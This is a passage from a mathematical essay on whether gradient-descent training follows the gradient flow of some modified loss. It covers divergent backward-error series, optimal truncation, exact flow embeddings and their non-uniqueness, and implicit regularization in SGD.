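That quantity is a modified energy, the counterpart of a modified loss. A method is symplectic if its steps preserve a certain kind of area in the space of positions and momenta, as exact Hamiltonian motion does. For all such methods, as Hairer and Zbinden (2012), in *On conjugate-symplecticity of B-series integrators*, explain, the modified flow is Hamiltonian at every order, with a modified energy that is a series in powers of h. In terms of trees, a Hamiltonian flow needs the coefficient to change sign whenever the root moves to a neighbouring dot, and symplectic methods satisfy this for trees of every size. (Each term of the series exists, but the sum need not. Skeel and Hardy (2001), in *Practical construction of modified Hamiltonians*, point out that modified equations are in general only asymptotic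 expansions.)

Energies and losses differ because composing two area-preserving maps gives another area-preserving map, whereas composing two maps with symmetric Jacobians usually gives a map whose Jacobian is not symmetric. A long Hamiltonian flow therefore preserves area, as a single symplectic step does, and nothing has to be cancelled.

Numerical analysts knew well before the machine-learning papers that gradient structure was a problem for modified equations. *Qualitative properties of modified equations* (Gonzalez, Higham and Stuart, 1999) gives a general way to prove that modified equations inherit properties shared by a system and the method simulating it. The argument applies to any one-step method and covers conserved quantities, reversibility, fixed points, Hamiltonian structure and volume preservation. The paper also gives a counterexample in which a gradient system and a gradient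 numerical method share a global property that the modified equations lack. This counterexample concerns behaviour across the whole space, whereas the curl appears at a single point, so the two are separate obstacles to carrying gradient structure over from the steps to the flow.

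## Why does the series diverge, and where is it best cut off?

Backward error analysis supplies a correction to the flow at every order. For most losses, at a fixed step size h, adding corrections brings the flow closer to the gradient-descent steps up to some order, after which adding more makes the match worse.

A series converges at a given h if its partial sums approach a limit as we add terms. For an asymptotic series, we keep the number of terms fixed and let h shrink, and the error falls like a power of h. The series 1 + h + 2h² + 6h³ + …, whose n-th term is n!hⁿ, is asymptotic but never converges. The n-th term is nh times the one before, so the terms shrink until n reaches 1/h and grow after that. At h = 0.1 the smallest terms, at n = 9 and n = 10, are about 0.00036, but the term at n = 25 is 1.55. At h = 0.05 the smallest terms, at n = 19 and n = 20, are about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Halving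 h therefore doubles the number of useful terms and makes the smallest term more than 15,000 times smaller.

Mathematicians used such series long before they could justify them. In the paper with the example dy/dt = y², Hairer and Lubich quote Gauss, who in 1799 wanted a proof that these series come close to the true value if stopped early enough. They also quote Abel, who in 1826 called divergent series "an invention of the devil".

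### What makes the terms grow

Later corrections contain higher derivatives of L and more combinations of them. In the tree notation of the previous section, the first correction has one tree, the second has two, the third has four and the ninth has 719. If the gradient is analytic and bounded by M out to a distance R in the complex plane, Cauchy's formula bounds its k-th derivative by k!M/Rᵏ. For a function with a singularity at distance R, the derivatives grow at roughly this rate.

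Rapid growth of the high derivatives alone can make the series diverge. *Numerical Geometric Integration* (Hairer, 1999) applies the trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends of a step, to dy/dx = f(x). Each correction is a constant times a single derivative of f. The constants shrink like (2π)⁻ᵏ, but if the derivatives grow like k!/Rᵏ, the series diverges at every step size.

Combinations of low-order derivatives alone can also make the series diverge, as the cubic loss below shows. A quadratic loss avoids both causes of divergence, so its series converges for small enough steps. That series still diverges at the edge of stability, where hλ is near 2, which is why *Rod Flow* applies backward error analysis to a transformed variable instead of to the iterates.

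### A cubic loss

Take L = θ³/3 with θ above 0. The gradient is θ², and gradient descent moves θ to θ − hθ². Changing the signs in Hairer and Lubich's series for dy/dt = y² and integrating gives the modified loss

θ³/3 + hθ⁴/4 + (3/10)h²θ⁵ + (4/9)h³θ⁶ + (31/42)h⁴θ⁷ + …

If we write z = hθ, a step takes z to z − z², so the same coefficients serve for every step size. The corrected flow is

dθ/dt = −θ² ( 1 + z + (3/2)z² + (8/3)z³ + (31/6)z⁴ + (157/15)z⁵ + … ).

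The ratios of successive coefficients are 1, 1.5, 1.78, 1.94 and 2.03. They seem to be levelling off near 2, which would make the series converge for z below ½.

We can compute more terms of the series from Julia's equation, which here is v(z − z²) = (1 − 2z)v(z), where v is the flow's velocity. The equation holds because a step carries each short piece of the flow's path onto a later piece and multiplies its length by the slope of the map, 1 − 2z. Comparing powers of z on the two sides gives each coefficient in terms of the earlier ones. The last column of the table gives the size of each correction at z = 0.4, as a fraction of the uncorrected speed θ².

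| Correction | Coefficient | Ratio to the previous one | Size at z = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 10.5 | 2.03 | 0.107 |
| 10th | 375 | 2.00 | 0.039 |
| 15th | 11,768 | 2.04 | 0.013 |
| 20th | 381,119 | 2.14 | 0.0042 |
| 22nd | 1.61 million | 1.90 | 0.0028 |
| 24th | 2.73 million | 1.33 | 0.0008 |
| 25th | 18.9 million | 6.92 | 0.0021 |
| 26th | 86.8 million | 4.60 | 0.0039 |
| 27th | 56.0 million | 0.64 | 0.0010 |
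| 28th | −1,007 million | −18.0 | −0.0073 |

The coefficients become erratic after the 22nd correction, and the 28th is the first negative one. From the 4th to the 22nd, every ratio lies between 1.8 and 2.3, so someone who stopped at the 22nd would probably conclude that the series converges.

A finite list of coefficients cannot prove that the series diverges, and plots can mislead too. *Backward Error Analysis*, a chapter of lecture notes, plots truncations for dy/dt = y². Truncations with an odd number of corrections have a spurious stationary point, like the earlier one at y = 50. This point moves towards zero as we add corrections, from 1/h with one correction to 0.74/h with three and 0.64/h with five. The chapter treats this as a sign of divergence, but a series that converged for z below ½ would show much the same drift.

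The proof uses the iterative logarithm, from the study of iterated functions. For a map of the form z plus higher powers of z, this is the velocity field whose flow formally reproduces the map after one unit of time. For z − z², it is our corrected flow. *Julia's equation and differential transcendence* (Aschenbrenner and Bergweiler, 2013) combines results of Baker, Szekeres, Erdős and Jabotinsky to show that, among such maps that are analytic on the whole complex plane except for poles, only z/(1 − cz), with c constant, has an iterative logarithm that converges near zero. The map z − z² is a polynomial and does not have the form z/(1 − cz), so its series diverges at every nonzero z. Setting c = −1 gives z/(1 + z), which is exactly what gradient flow on θ³/3 does in time h, so that flow needs no correction.

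The result is less surprising if we think about fractions of a step. A convergent velocity series would give a convergent series for half a step, a third of a step and every other fraction. *Logarithms of iteration matrices, and proof of a conjecture* (Aschenbrenner, 2010) reports theorems of Baker, Écalle and Liverpool showing that if the full step has a convergent series, then either every fraction does, or only the whole multiples of one particular fraction do. The map z − z² is an example of the second case.

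This settles the cubic example but does not show that the series diverges for every non-quadratic loss. *The life-span of backward error analysis for numerical integrators* (Hairer and Lubich, 1997) calls the series "usually divergent" for numerical methods in general. Divergence also does not rule out an exact flow. As Aschenbrenner and Bergweiler mention, Écalle proved that the iterative logarithm of a convergent series of this form always has a Borel sum. Borel summation is a standard way of assigning a function to certain divergent series.

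### A cut-off from a bound

The usual place to cut off an asymptotic series is at its smallest term. For the cubic loss at z = 0.4, the 24th correction is the smallest of the first 28. For a general loss we can't list the terms, but we can bound them, and Hairer and Lubich use such a bound to choose the cut-off in their theorem.

For gradient descent, their theorem assumes that the gradient g extends to an analytic function of complex parameters. It must be bounded by M wherever each parameter is within a distance R of its starting value, with the size of g measured by adding the absolute values of its components. The theorem then defines

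h₀ = R/(2e²νM),

where ν depends on the numerical method. For gradient descent ν is about 2.59, so h₀ is about R/(38M). Suppose h is at most h₀/2, and let N be the largest integer with hN ≤ h₀. If we keep N terms of the flow, counting −g as the first, the flow misses the next iterate by at most

0.032 R e^(−h₀/h).

To choose N, Hairer and Lubich bound the n-th term of the series by a constant times (εn)ⁿ, where ε = 2eνMh/R. Like n!hⁿ, (εn)ⁿ first falls and then rises. It reaches its minimum, e^(−h₀/h), at n = 1/(eε) = h₀/h. The error bound is therefore exponentially small in 1/h, rather than just a power of h.

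With R = M = 1, h₀ is about 0.026. At h = 0.001, N is 26, so we keep 25 corrections, and the error is at most about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. At h = 0.01, N is 2, so we keep only the first correction, and the error bound is about 0.0023. This bound is weak because the whole step is at most 0.01 long. Above h = 0.013, the theorem does not apply.

R and M depend on the parameters, so N does too. On the cubic loss, h₀ is largest when R = θ. The gradient is then at most 4θ² within distance R of θ, and h₀ is about 1/(153θ). Doubling θ therefore roughly halves N.

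Networks often violate the analyticity assumption. ReLU, a common activation function, has a kink at zero, so in a ReLU network R cannot exceed the distance to the nearest parameter setting at which some unit's input crosses zero for some training example.

### The best order can be much higher

The theorem's N minimises a bound on the terms, and the actual best order may be far higher. At the largest step the theorem covers on the cubic loss, hθ = 1/306, N is 2. The error bound is then 0.0043θ, which is larger than the step itself (0.0033θ). The actual error with one correction is about 5 × 10⁻⁸θ, about 80,000 times smaller than the bound, and adding the second correction would reduce it by another factor of about 170.

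Other proofs give other cut-offs. Hairer's 1999 notes replace h₀ with R/(4eνM), about R/(28M) for gradient descent. Reich (1996), in *Backward error analysis for numerical integrators*, constructs the corrections differently, and minimising the resulting bound gives a cut-off near R/(8eMh). With one parameter, R = M = 1 and h = 0.001, the three cut-offs are 26, 35 and about 46 terms. They differ only because the proofs estimate the error differently. The gap can be much wider with many parameters, because Reich measures the gradient by its largest component, whereas Hairer and Lubich use a sum, which could be up to a million times larger in a network with a million parameters.

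Reich also defines the best order directly, as the one that minimises the largest one-step error over a chosen region. I think this definition is better for judging predictive fit because it is based on the errors themselves. However, the best order then depends on the region, and there is no general formula for it.

Hairer acknowledges that the estimates of the permitted step size are "often too pessimistic". For a pendulum simulated with the implicit midpoint rule, Hairer's theorem guarantees good long-term energy conservation for step sizes below about 0.00125, but in the simulation, a modified energy with only one correction was conserved extremely well at step sizes up to about 0.7.

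This affects how much we can learn about training from the theorem. Barrett and Dherin cite it to define a "moderate learning rate regime", the learning rates below h₀ = CR/M, where C depends only on the numerical method. They reason that each learning rate in this range has an optimal truncation, so the corrections after the first probably contribute as well. At the top of the range, the optimal truncation would be the first correction alone. They do not calculate h₀, but say their experiments strongly suggest that the regime overlaps substantially with typical learning rates.

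The theorem gives little support for that overlap. Cauchy's bound implies that the sharpness is at most M/R, so the condition h ≤ h₀/2 can hold only if h times the sharpness is below about 0.013. Gradient descent on a parabola remains stable until this product reaches 2, about 150 times higher. Networks training near the edge of stability are therefore far outside the theorem's range. A truncated flow may still predict their training well, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

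### How long the fit lasts

Small errors at each step can still add up to a large one. How fast they do so depends on whether neighbouring paths of the flow converge or separate. Hairer and Lubich let μ be the exponential rate at which they separate, and assume that the run and the original flow both stay in a bounded region where the gradient is analytic. The truncated flow then remains exponentially close to the iterates for a time that depends on μ:

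- If μ is negative, the fit lasts indefinitely. This happens when L curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount.
- If μ is zero, the fit lasts for a time of order 1/h², or about 1/h³ steps. A convex loss with some flat directions is an example.
- If μ is positive, it lasts for a time of order 1/h, or about 1/h² steps. This is the relevant case for neural networks, whose losses curve downwards in places.

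The last result holds because each step adds an error of about e^(−h₀/h), which grows by a factor of at most about e^(μT) over a time T. As long as T is below h₀/(2μh), this factor is at most about e^(h₀/(2h)), so the error stays below about e^(−h₀/(2h)).

Flow on L without corrections can need a step size that shrinks exponentially as the time horizon grows. In that case, halving the step size adds only a fixed amount to the guaranteed time, whereas halving it with the optimal truncation doubles that time.

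Reich shows that when paths separate, the error stays exponentially small up to time c/(2hK), where c is at most R/(8eM) and K is the largest rate at which the corrected velocity changes with position. With R = M = K = 1, h = 0.001 and the largest allowed c, this is about 23 units of time, or 23,000 steps, and the error at the end is about 10⁻¹⁰.

Near a saddle point, where paths separate quickly, the truncated flow can follow training more closely if it doesn't have to start exactly where training starts. Hairer and Lubich show that, for small enough h, some path of the truncated flow stays exponentially close to the run for as long as the run remains near the saddle. The proof requires the Hessian at the saddle to have no zero eigenvalues, so it excludes saddles with flat directions.

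### What the cut-off does for uniqueness

Earlier, a more detailed function never lost to a simpler one unless we charged for the detail. Truncations of a divergent series behave differently. Beyond some order, extra terms make the predictions worse, so accuracy alone selects a finite number of them and nobody has to tune a penalty on complexity. (With several parameters, the flow selected is usually not the gradient flow of any function if it goes beyond the first correction.)

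However, this does not select a single function. On a one-parameter loss with R = M = 1 and h = 0.001, the truncations with 26, 35 and 46 terms all have one-step error bounds of about 10⁻¹³ or less. Training commonly uses 32-bit numbers, which round values near 1 by up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the differences between the three would be too small to detect in such a run.

Some candidate modified losses also lie outside the series. For fixed h₀, the function e^(−h₀/h) shrinks faster than any power of h as h → 0, so every coefficient of its expansion in powers of h is zero. We can add e^(−h₀/h) times any smooth function of θ to a modified loss without changing any of the corrections. If the added function is of moderate size, the predictions change by an amount comparable to the error the theorem already allows.

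Choosing the best order separately at each point doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the order changes with θ and the pieces would not quite meet. Using one order everywhere avoids these gaps, but functions cut off at different orders can differ greatly outside the region where they predict well. On the cubic loss, the truncations with one correction and with five give speeds that agree to within about two parts in a million at hθ = 0.001. At hθ = 1, the speed is 2θ² with one correction and almost 22θ² with five. Either truncation is good enough to predict a run that stays where hθ is small, but if the objective is supposed to be one particular function, the cut-off doesn't identify it.

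## Can one function fit every step exactly, and is it the only one?

For the cubic loss L = θ³/3, there is a function whose gradient flow reproduces the gradient-descent step exactly from every θ between 0 and 1/(2h), even though the series diverges at every θ above 0.

### Exact fits where the series diverges

The exact flow for the cubic comes from a theorem of Szekeres and Kopell. *All, most, some?* (Eynard-Bontemps and Navas, 2024) states the theorem for smooth invertible maps of the interval from 0 up to 1. If such a map fixes 0 and moves every other point, exactly one continuously differentiable velocity field carries each point to its image in one unit of time. A gradient-descent step on the cubic is a map of this kind near 0.

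We can also compute the velocity using Julia's equation, in which the velocity at the next iterate equals the velocity at the current one times the slope of the map. We follow the run down towards 0, where the velocity is very close to −θ², and divide that velocity by the product of the slopes at all the steps taken to get there. For a run starting at hθ = 0.4, this gives an initial speed of 2.514θ². The truncation with one correction gives 1.4θ², and the truncation with five gives 2.05θ².

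The exact field is infinitely differentiable at 0, by a result of Takens cited in *Almost reducibility, distortion and local perfection for diffeomorphisms of one-manifolds* (Eynard-Bontemps and Militon, 2025). Its Taylor series there is the divergent series of the previous section.

An ordinary minimum, with positive curvature λ, is easier. Put the minimum at θ = 0 and suppose hλ is between 0 and 1. Close to the minimum, each step multiplies θ by roughly 1 − hλ. In the 1880s Koenigs found a change of coordinate that makes this exact for analytic maps, and Sternberg extended the idea to smooth ones in 1957. If θₙ is the n-th iterate of a run that starts at θ, the new coordinate is

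u(θ) = lim θₙ/(1−hλ)ⁿ as n → ∞.

Starting one step later shifts n by one, so each step multiplies u by exactly 1 − hλ. Gradient descent therefore acts on u as it would on a parabola, and the flow du/dt = (log(1−hλ)/h) u fits every step. In terms of θ, the velocity is (log(1−hλ)/h) u/u′, where u′ is the derivative of u. With one parameter, any such velocity is the negative gradient of some function, so an exact modified loss exists near the minimum.

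### Jumps and folds

Gradient descent on a parabola converges for hλ below 2, but the construction above stops working at hλ = 1, where every starting point lands on the minimum in one step. Distinct paths of a smooth flow never merge. Above hλ = 1, each step jumps over the minimum, and a flow on a line cannot cross a point where its velocity is zero. Letting the velocity change with time doesn't help. *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Kuntz, 2026) shows that no flow on the line takes every θ to −θ, which is the gradient-descent step at hλ = 2, because two paths that swap order would have to meet.

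An exact fit can also fail away from the minimum. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) analyses gradient descent on L = ¼(θ²−1)², which has minima at ±1 and a barrier at 0. The curvature at each minimum is 2, so at h = 0.4 we have hλ = 0.8 and an exact fit exists nearby. But the curvature grows with distance from 0 and passes 1/h at θ = 1.080. Beyond that point, increasing θ decreases the next iterate, so two different starting points can have the same next iterate. After one step, a run that starts at 1.158 lands exactly on the minimum at 1, which a smooth flow could not reach in finite time. A run that starts at 1.871 lands on top of the barrier, and a run that starts at 2 jumps past both the minimum and the barrier to −0.4, then converges to the other minimum.

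This loss has a fold at every step size because its curvature has no upper limit. With smaller steps, the fold is further out (θ = 5.8 at h = 0.01). A loss whose curvature stays below 1/h everywhere has no fold.

Hofmann finds cycles at larger steps. When h is between 1 and about 1.236, runs can settle into alternating between two points on either side of a minimum, such as 0.815 and 1.116 at h = 1.1. No gradient flow can cycle like this, however many parameters there are, because the function always falls along the path, so the path never returns to a point it has left.

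### From a minimum to the next maximum

Even without jumps or folds, an exact fit near a minimum may not extend smoothly to the nearest maximum. For example, L = ½θ² − θ³/3 has a minimum at 0 and a maximum at 1. With step size h = 0.9, each step takes θ to 0.1θ + 0.9θ². This map is increasing between 0 and 1, and a run that starts there decreases towards 0. From 0.5 it goes to 0.275, 0.096, 0.018 and 0.002.

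Koenigs's construction also works at the maximum, where each step multiplies the distance from 1 by about 1.9. This gives two flows, one built from each end, and both reproduce every step in between. By the uniqueness part of the Szekeres–Kopell theorem, each is the only such flow with a continuously differentiable velocity at its own end. A modified loss with a continuous second derivative on the whole interval, including the ends, would therefore have to produce both flows, which is possible only if they are the same.

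These flows are not the same. Karlin and McGregor (1968) proved when such flows agree in *Embedding iterates of analytic functions with two fixed points into continuous groups*. According to a forum post by tommy1, *The mystery of 2 fixpoints*, their theorem says that for a wide class of analytic maps, the flows agree only if the map is a ratio of two linear functions. A gradient-descent step on a polynomial loss is a polynomial, so the only polynomial losses that meet this condition are quadratics, which don't have a minimum next to a maximum.

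In this example, the speeds of the two flows differ by at most about 0.014%, even at h = 0.9. If we choose the flow that is smooth at the minimum, its modified loss is still differentiable at the maximum, but the second derivative keeps oscillating by about 0.13% either way as θ approaches 1, without converging. The oscillation is too small to notice in a training run, but it means that no function meets the exact requirement.

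Eynard-Bontemps and Militon note that the fields from the two ends generically differ, so an exact fit on the whole interval typically fails. But *Local density of diffeomorphisms with large centralizers* (Bonatti, Crovisier and colleagues, 2007) proves that, for maps that are linear near both ends, an arbitrarily small change to the map and its slope can make the two fields agree. For gradient descent, this is a small change in the gradient and curvature of L. Whether an exact fit exists can therefore depend on features of L too small to measure.

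### Several parameters

With more than one parameter, a flow can go around a minimum instead of through it, so a step that jumps over the minimum doesn't always rule out an exact fit. Kuehn and Kuntz prove that if a differentiable flow reproduces a map, even with a velocity that changes over time, the determinant of the map's Jacobian is positive everywhere. For a gradient-descent step, this determinant is the product of 1 − hλ over the eigenvalues λ of the Hessian. If an odd number of eigenvalues are above 1/h, the determinant is negative and no differentiable flow can reproduce the step.

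An even number passes this test, but a flow that doesn't change over time must also pass a stricter one, which is that the linear part of the step at the minimum must be the exponential of a real matrix. For a symmetric matrix like ours, Culver's condition, quoted in *The embedding flows of C∞ hyperbolic diffeomorphisms* (Zhang, 2014), requires every negative eigenvalue to occur an even number of times. Two sharp directions that both have hλ = 1.5 can pass, but if one has hλ = 1.501 instead, no such differentiable flow fits.

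Requiring the steps to follow gradient flow is stricter still. Near a minimum, the linear part of gradient flow on a twice-differentiable function is the exponential of a symmetric matrix, so its eigenvalues are all positive. An exact modified loss of this kind can therefore exist around a minimum only if the sharpness there is below 1/h. Gradient descent can also converge to minima with sharpness between 1/h and the stability limit of 2/h, but no such function fits its steps around them.

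When the curvature is below 1/h, Zhang's results guarantee a smooth exact flow near any minimum without flat directions. Trained networks usually have many flat directions, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Even where the exact flow exists, it need not be a gradient flow, as the curl in the second correction suggests. For L = ½x² + y² + ½xy² with h = 0.1, we can solve for the exact flow near the minimum at the origin to second order in x and y. Its x-velocity changes with y at the rate −1.311y, and its y-velocity changes with x at the rate −1.317y. In a gradient flow, these rates would be equal. Matching the steps fixes both numbers, so no function with continuous third derivatives fits exactly around this minimum. This example shows that a modified loss can fail at a fixed step size, whereas the series argument showed only that it fails at order h² as h shrinks.

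### How rare exact fits are

*Vector fields generate few diffeomorphisms* (Palis, 1974) shows that, in general, flows reproduce few diffeomorphisms, which are smooth maps with smooth inverses. *A necessary and sufficient condition for a self-diffeomorphism of a smooth manifold* (Rolland, 2022) describes "few" in technical terms. The maps that some flow reproduces form a first-category set, meaning a countable union of nowhere dense sets.

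A set that is small in this sense can still have members arbitrarily close to every point, as the rational numbers do on the number line. Bonatti and colleagues show that, in one or two dimensions, the space of maps similarly contains whole regions where every map is arbitrarily close to others that a flow reproduces. They left open whether this also happens in three or more dimensions.

Palis's theorem concerns all smooth invertible maps of a compact space. With several parameters, gradient-descent steps are a special class of maps because their Jacobians are symmetric, so the theorem doesn't show that most losses lack an exact fit. I think the obstructions above are better evidence because they apply directly to gradient descent and we can check them by looking at the Hessian.

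### Functions that change during the step

Most of the obstacles disappear if the function may change with time. Let the parameters move from θ to θ − h g(θ) in a straight line at constant velocity. In a convex region where the sharpness stays below 1/h, no two of these moving points are ever in the same place at the same moment. After time t, the velocity at each point is then minus the gradient of a function Uₜ, whose value at θ − t g(θ) is

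L(θ) − (t/2)|g(θ)|².

We can check this by differentiating the expression with respect to the starting point θ, which gives g − tHg = (I − tH)g. By the chain rule, this derivative also equals (I − tH) times the gradient of Uₜ, so that gradient is g(θ), as required.

On the parabola ½θ² with h = 0.5, Uₜ steepens from ½θ² to θ² during each step, then resets to ½θ² for the next. Its average curvature over the step is 1.386, which is also the curvature of the exact modified loss 0.693θ². With several parameters, the construction works whether or not the second correction has curl, because a sequence of gradient flows of different functions can produce maps that no single gradient flow can.

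This function fits every step exactly, but the fit is trivial. It only restates the update rule as a movement, and at the start of every step the function is L. It is also only one of many functions that fit exactly. In *Continuous Averaging in Dynamical Systems*, Treschev proves that if a time-dependent analytic flow reproduces a map, so does one whose velocity repeats smoothly from step to step, without the sudden reset. Treschev adds that this velocity field is "obviously not unique".

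Adding dimensions allows even more maps to be embedded in flows. Jones calls the embedding problem easily solved once the space can be enlarged, and Kuehn and Kuntz show that one extra dimension is enough for any smooth invertible map. Rosca and colleagues also enlarge the space by using complex-valued parameters. But a flow in the larger space doesn't give us a function of θ alone.

### Many exact fits with one parameter

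When a fixed function fits every step exactly, others usually do too. Suppose there is only one parameter, and a gradient descent step moves it from θ₀ to θ₁. The flow must take time h to cover that distance, but gradient descent doesn't determine how its speed varies on the way. We can choose almost any positive speeds between θ₀ and θ₁, as long as the crossing takes time h and the speeds at the two ends satisfy Julia's equation. That equation then determines the speeds across each later step. The resulting flow reproduces the gradient descent step from every starting point on that side of the minimum, including points the original run never visited.

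For the map θ → θ/2, which is gradient descent on a parabola with hλ = 0.5, we can write down all these flows. For θ above 0 they are

dθ/dt = −(log 2/h) θ w(log₂θ),

where w is any positive continuous function that repeats with period 1 and for which 1/w averages 1. To see that they fit, let s = log₂θ. A step lowers s by exactly 1, and s falls at the rate w(s)/h. The time the flow takes is therefore h times the integral of 1/w over one full period, which is h wherever the period starts. The same formula works below 0, with |θ| inside the logarithm and possibly a different w.

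Setting w = 1 gives 0.693θ² at h = 0.5. Another choice is 1/w = 1 + 0.9 sin(2πs). Starting from θ = 1, both flows reach 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two, but halfway through the first step the flow with w = 1 is at 0.707 and the other is at 0.618. Gradient descent only produces values at whole steps, so the two flows can't be distinguished from its data.

Requiring the modified loss to have a second derivative at its minimum leaves only 0.693θ². That derivative is the limit of (log 2/h) w(log₂θ) as θ approaches 0. Because log₂θ passes through infinitely many periods of w along the way, the limit exists only if w is constant, and the condition on its average then gives w = 1. The other functions are differentiable everywhere, and if w is smooth, they are infinitely differentiable everywhere except at the minimum.

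The choice affects the heights of the stationary points as well as the speed in mid-step. Their locations are the same as in L for every exact fit, because a point where the flow stands still is one that the step leaves unchanged. Hofmann's loss has two equally deep minima, and at h = 0.4 its steps don't fold between −1.08 and 1.08. In that region we can choose the speeds on the two sides of the barrier separately. The depth of a well is the integral of the squared speed over time, so making the speed more uneven on one side can make that well as deep as we like. Some exact fits therefore make the minimum at 1 far deeper than the one at −1, and others make it far shallower. An exact fit to every step is not enough if the objective is meant to rank two solutions.

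If we require a continuous second derivative at each minimum, the Szekeres–Kopell theorem leaves only one choice of speeds, and the two wells are again equally deep by symmetry. Requiring it at the barrier instead gives slightly different speeds, by Karlin and McGregor's theorem, and we cannot require it at both. The minimum seems more natural because training ends there, but that reason doesn't come from the data.

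The theorem requires only this much smoothness, and more isn't always available. According to *A connectedness result for commuting diffeomorphisms of the interval* (2009), Sergeraert constructed an infinitely differentiable map whose unique velocity field is not twice continuously differentiable. By Takens's result, this can happen only at points where the map agrees with the identity to every order. For gradient descent, this means the loss is flat to every order at those points.

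If we require only continuity, a fit almost always exists. Jones reports a theorem, due to Fine and Schweigert and to Fort, that a continuous invertible map of an interval belongs to a continuous flow if and only if it preserves order. The mismatch between a minimum and a maximum therefore arises only when we also require smoothness.

### Spirals

With two parameters, smoothness may not select anything. Take L = ½λ(x²+y²) with hλ = 1.5. Each step multiplies both parameters by −0.5, which halves the distance to the minimum and moves the point to the opposite side. A flow can do this by spiralling inwards, halving its distance and making half a turn in time h. It can also make one and a half turns, or two and a half, in either direction. If k is any whole number, positive, negative or zero, the flow with

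dr/dt = −(log 2/h) r and dφ/dt = (2k+1)π/h

fits every step from every starting point, where r is the distance from the minimum and φ is the angle. (Rolland gives a simpler example of the same ambiguity, the half-turn of a circle, which we can reach by rotating either way.)

There are infinitely many of these flows, and all are linear and therefore smooth. None is a gradient flow, because the curl has size 2|2k+1|π/h everywhere, which is never zero since 2k+1 is odd. More generally, because the sharpness is above 1/h, no function that is twice differentiable at the minimum satisfies the predictive-fit criterion exactly, even though L is a very simple loss and gradient descent halves the distance to its minimum at every step.

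At hλ = 0.5, by contrast, each step multiplies both parameters by 0.5. Infinitely many smooth flows fit these steps, because a spiral can make any whole number of turns per step. Only the flow with zero turns, which moves straight toward the minimum, is a gradient flow. Its function is (log 2/(2h))(x²+y²), and no other function twice differentiable at the minimum fits.

### What a single run leaves open

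So far, a fit has had to work from every starting point. Fitting a single run is a much weaker requirement. Suppose gradient descent on the parabola starts at 1 and goes to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. A flow fits this run if it takes time h to cross each interval between neighbouring iterates. The speeds in one interval no longer determine those in the next, and the run does not constrain the function above 1 or below 0.

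Requiring smoothness no longer leaves only one function either. We can start from 0.693θ² and slightly change the speeds inside every interval while keeping each crossing time the same. If the changes shrink fast enough as θ approaches 0, the new function is infinitely differentiable at the minimum as well. Infinitely many functions can be made this way, and they all fit every step even if we observe the run forever.

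With two or more parameters, some smooth function fits any finite run that never visits the same point twice. We can construct one by joining the iterates in order with a smooth curve that doesn't cross itself, then choosing a function that falls along the curve at the right rate and is level to either side of it. In the spiral example, gradient descent with hλ = 1.5 goes from (1, 0) to (−0.5, 0), then (0.25, 0), and never leaves the x-axis. The half-turn spiral passes through all these points, and for any finite number of steps, some function has that spiral as a gradient-flow path. This function predicts the run perfectly, but it has a valley that winds around the minimum, and L has no such valley.

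Far too many functions meet the criterion on a single run, but often none meets it from every starting point. Where some do, they are selected by requiring smoothness and a gradient, and we don't learn either requirement from watching training. Smoothness is especially hard to justify for ReLU networks, since their own loss has kinks, and a twice-differentiable modified loss would have to be smoother than the loss it replaces.

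## What should the function predict when the steps are random?

Gradient descent always takes the same next step from a given θ, but an SGD step also depends on the sampled batch. Two SGD runs from the same starting point soon separate, so no single flow follows both. "The trajectory" could mean one run with its batches known, the average of many runs, their distribution, or how often a long run visits each region of parameter space. The function that predicts best can be different for each.

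The sampling method matters too. Practitioners usually shuffle the data, go through all of it once (an epoch), then reshuffle. Much of the theory assumes sampling with replacement, where each batch is drawn at random from the full dataset, so some examples come up twice before others come up at all.

### The average over shuffled epochs

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a modified loss for the average over shuffles. Suppose an epoch has m batches with losses L₁, …, Lₘ, whose average is L, and write gₖ and Hₖ for the gradient and Hessian of Lₖ. Each step uses the gradient at the point that earlier steps have reached, and each earlier step has moved that point by about −h times its own gradient. At the end of the epoch the parameters are therefore at

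θ − mh g + h² Σ Hⱼgₖ + terms in (mh)³ and above,

where the sum runs over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j. Only this sum depends on the order. Every order has a reverse, so k comes before j in exactly half of them, and the average of the sum is ½(m²Hg − Σ Hₖgₖ).

An epoch lasts for a time mh. A flow with velocity −g + hf moves in that time to θ − mh g + mh²f + ½m²h²Hg, up to the same order. When we match the two, the m²Hg terms cancel and leave f = −(1/2m) Σ Hₖgₖ. This is minus the gradient of (1/4m) Σ|gₖ|², so the modified loss is

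L + (h/4m) Σ|gₖ|².

The average of |gₖ|² equals |g|² plus the average squared distance of gₖ from g, so the penalty splits into

(h/4)|g|² + (h/4m) Σ|gₖ − g|².

The |g|² part is Barrett and Dherin's penalty for full-batch gradient descent. The spread part is large where the batch gradients differ. It can be nonzero at a minimum of L, so it can move the minimum, which the |g|² part never does. If the network is large enough to fit every example perfectly, though, all the batch gradients are zero at that minimum, and so is the spread part. If we also average over the ways of dividing N examples into batches of size B, the spread part becomes h(N−B)/(4B(N−1)) times the total variance of the single-example gradients. For small batches, its strength therefore depends on the ratio h/B.

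Individual runs scatter around this average. After one epoch the scatter is only of order h², because every run uses the same examples in a different order. If the examples were sampled with replacement, it would be of order h. Smith and colleagues also describe a schedule that removes the scatter at order h² by running one epoch and then going through the same batches in reverse. A single run of this kind ends where the flow does, up to terms in (mh)³.

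Neglecting those terms is the weak point of the derivation, because mh is rarely small. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, so an epoch with batches of 32 has about 1,560 steps. At h = 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016), mh is about 24, and the expansion can be accurate only in directions where the curvature is well below 0.04.

*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) drops the assumption that mh times the Hessian is small, but still requires mh times the gradient to be small. In flat directions, the result reduces to the spread penalty above. In directions where mhλ is well above 1 but hλ is below 1, the penalty is weaker, roughly in proportion to 1/(mhλ), and the average run behaves much like full-batch gradient descent. The correction weights the gradient variances differently for each parameter, so in general it is no longer a single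 penalty added to L.

### Tests on an image classifier

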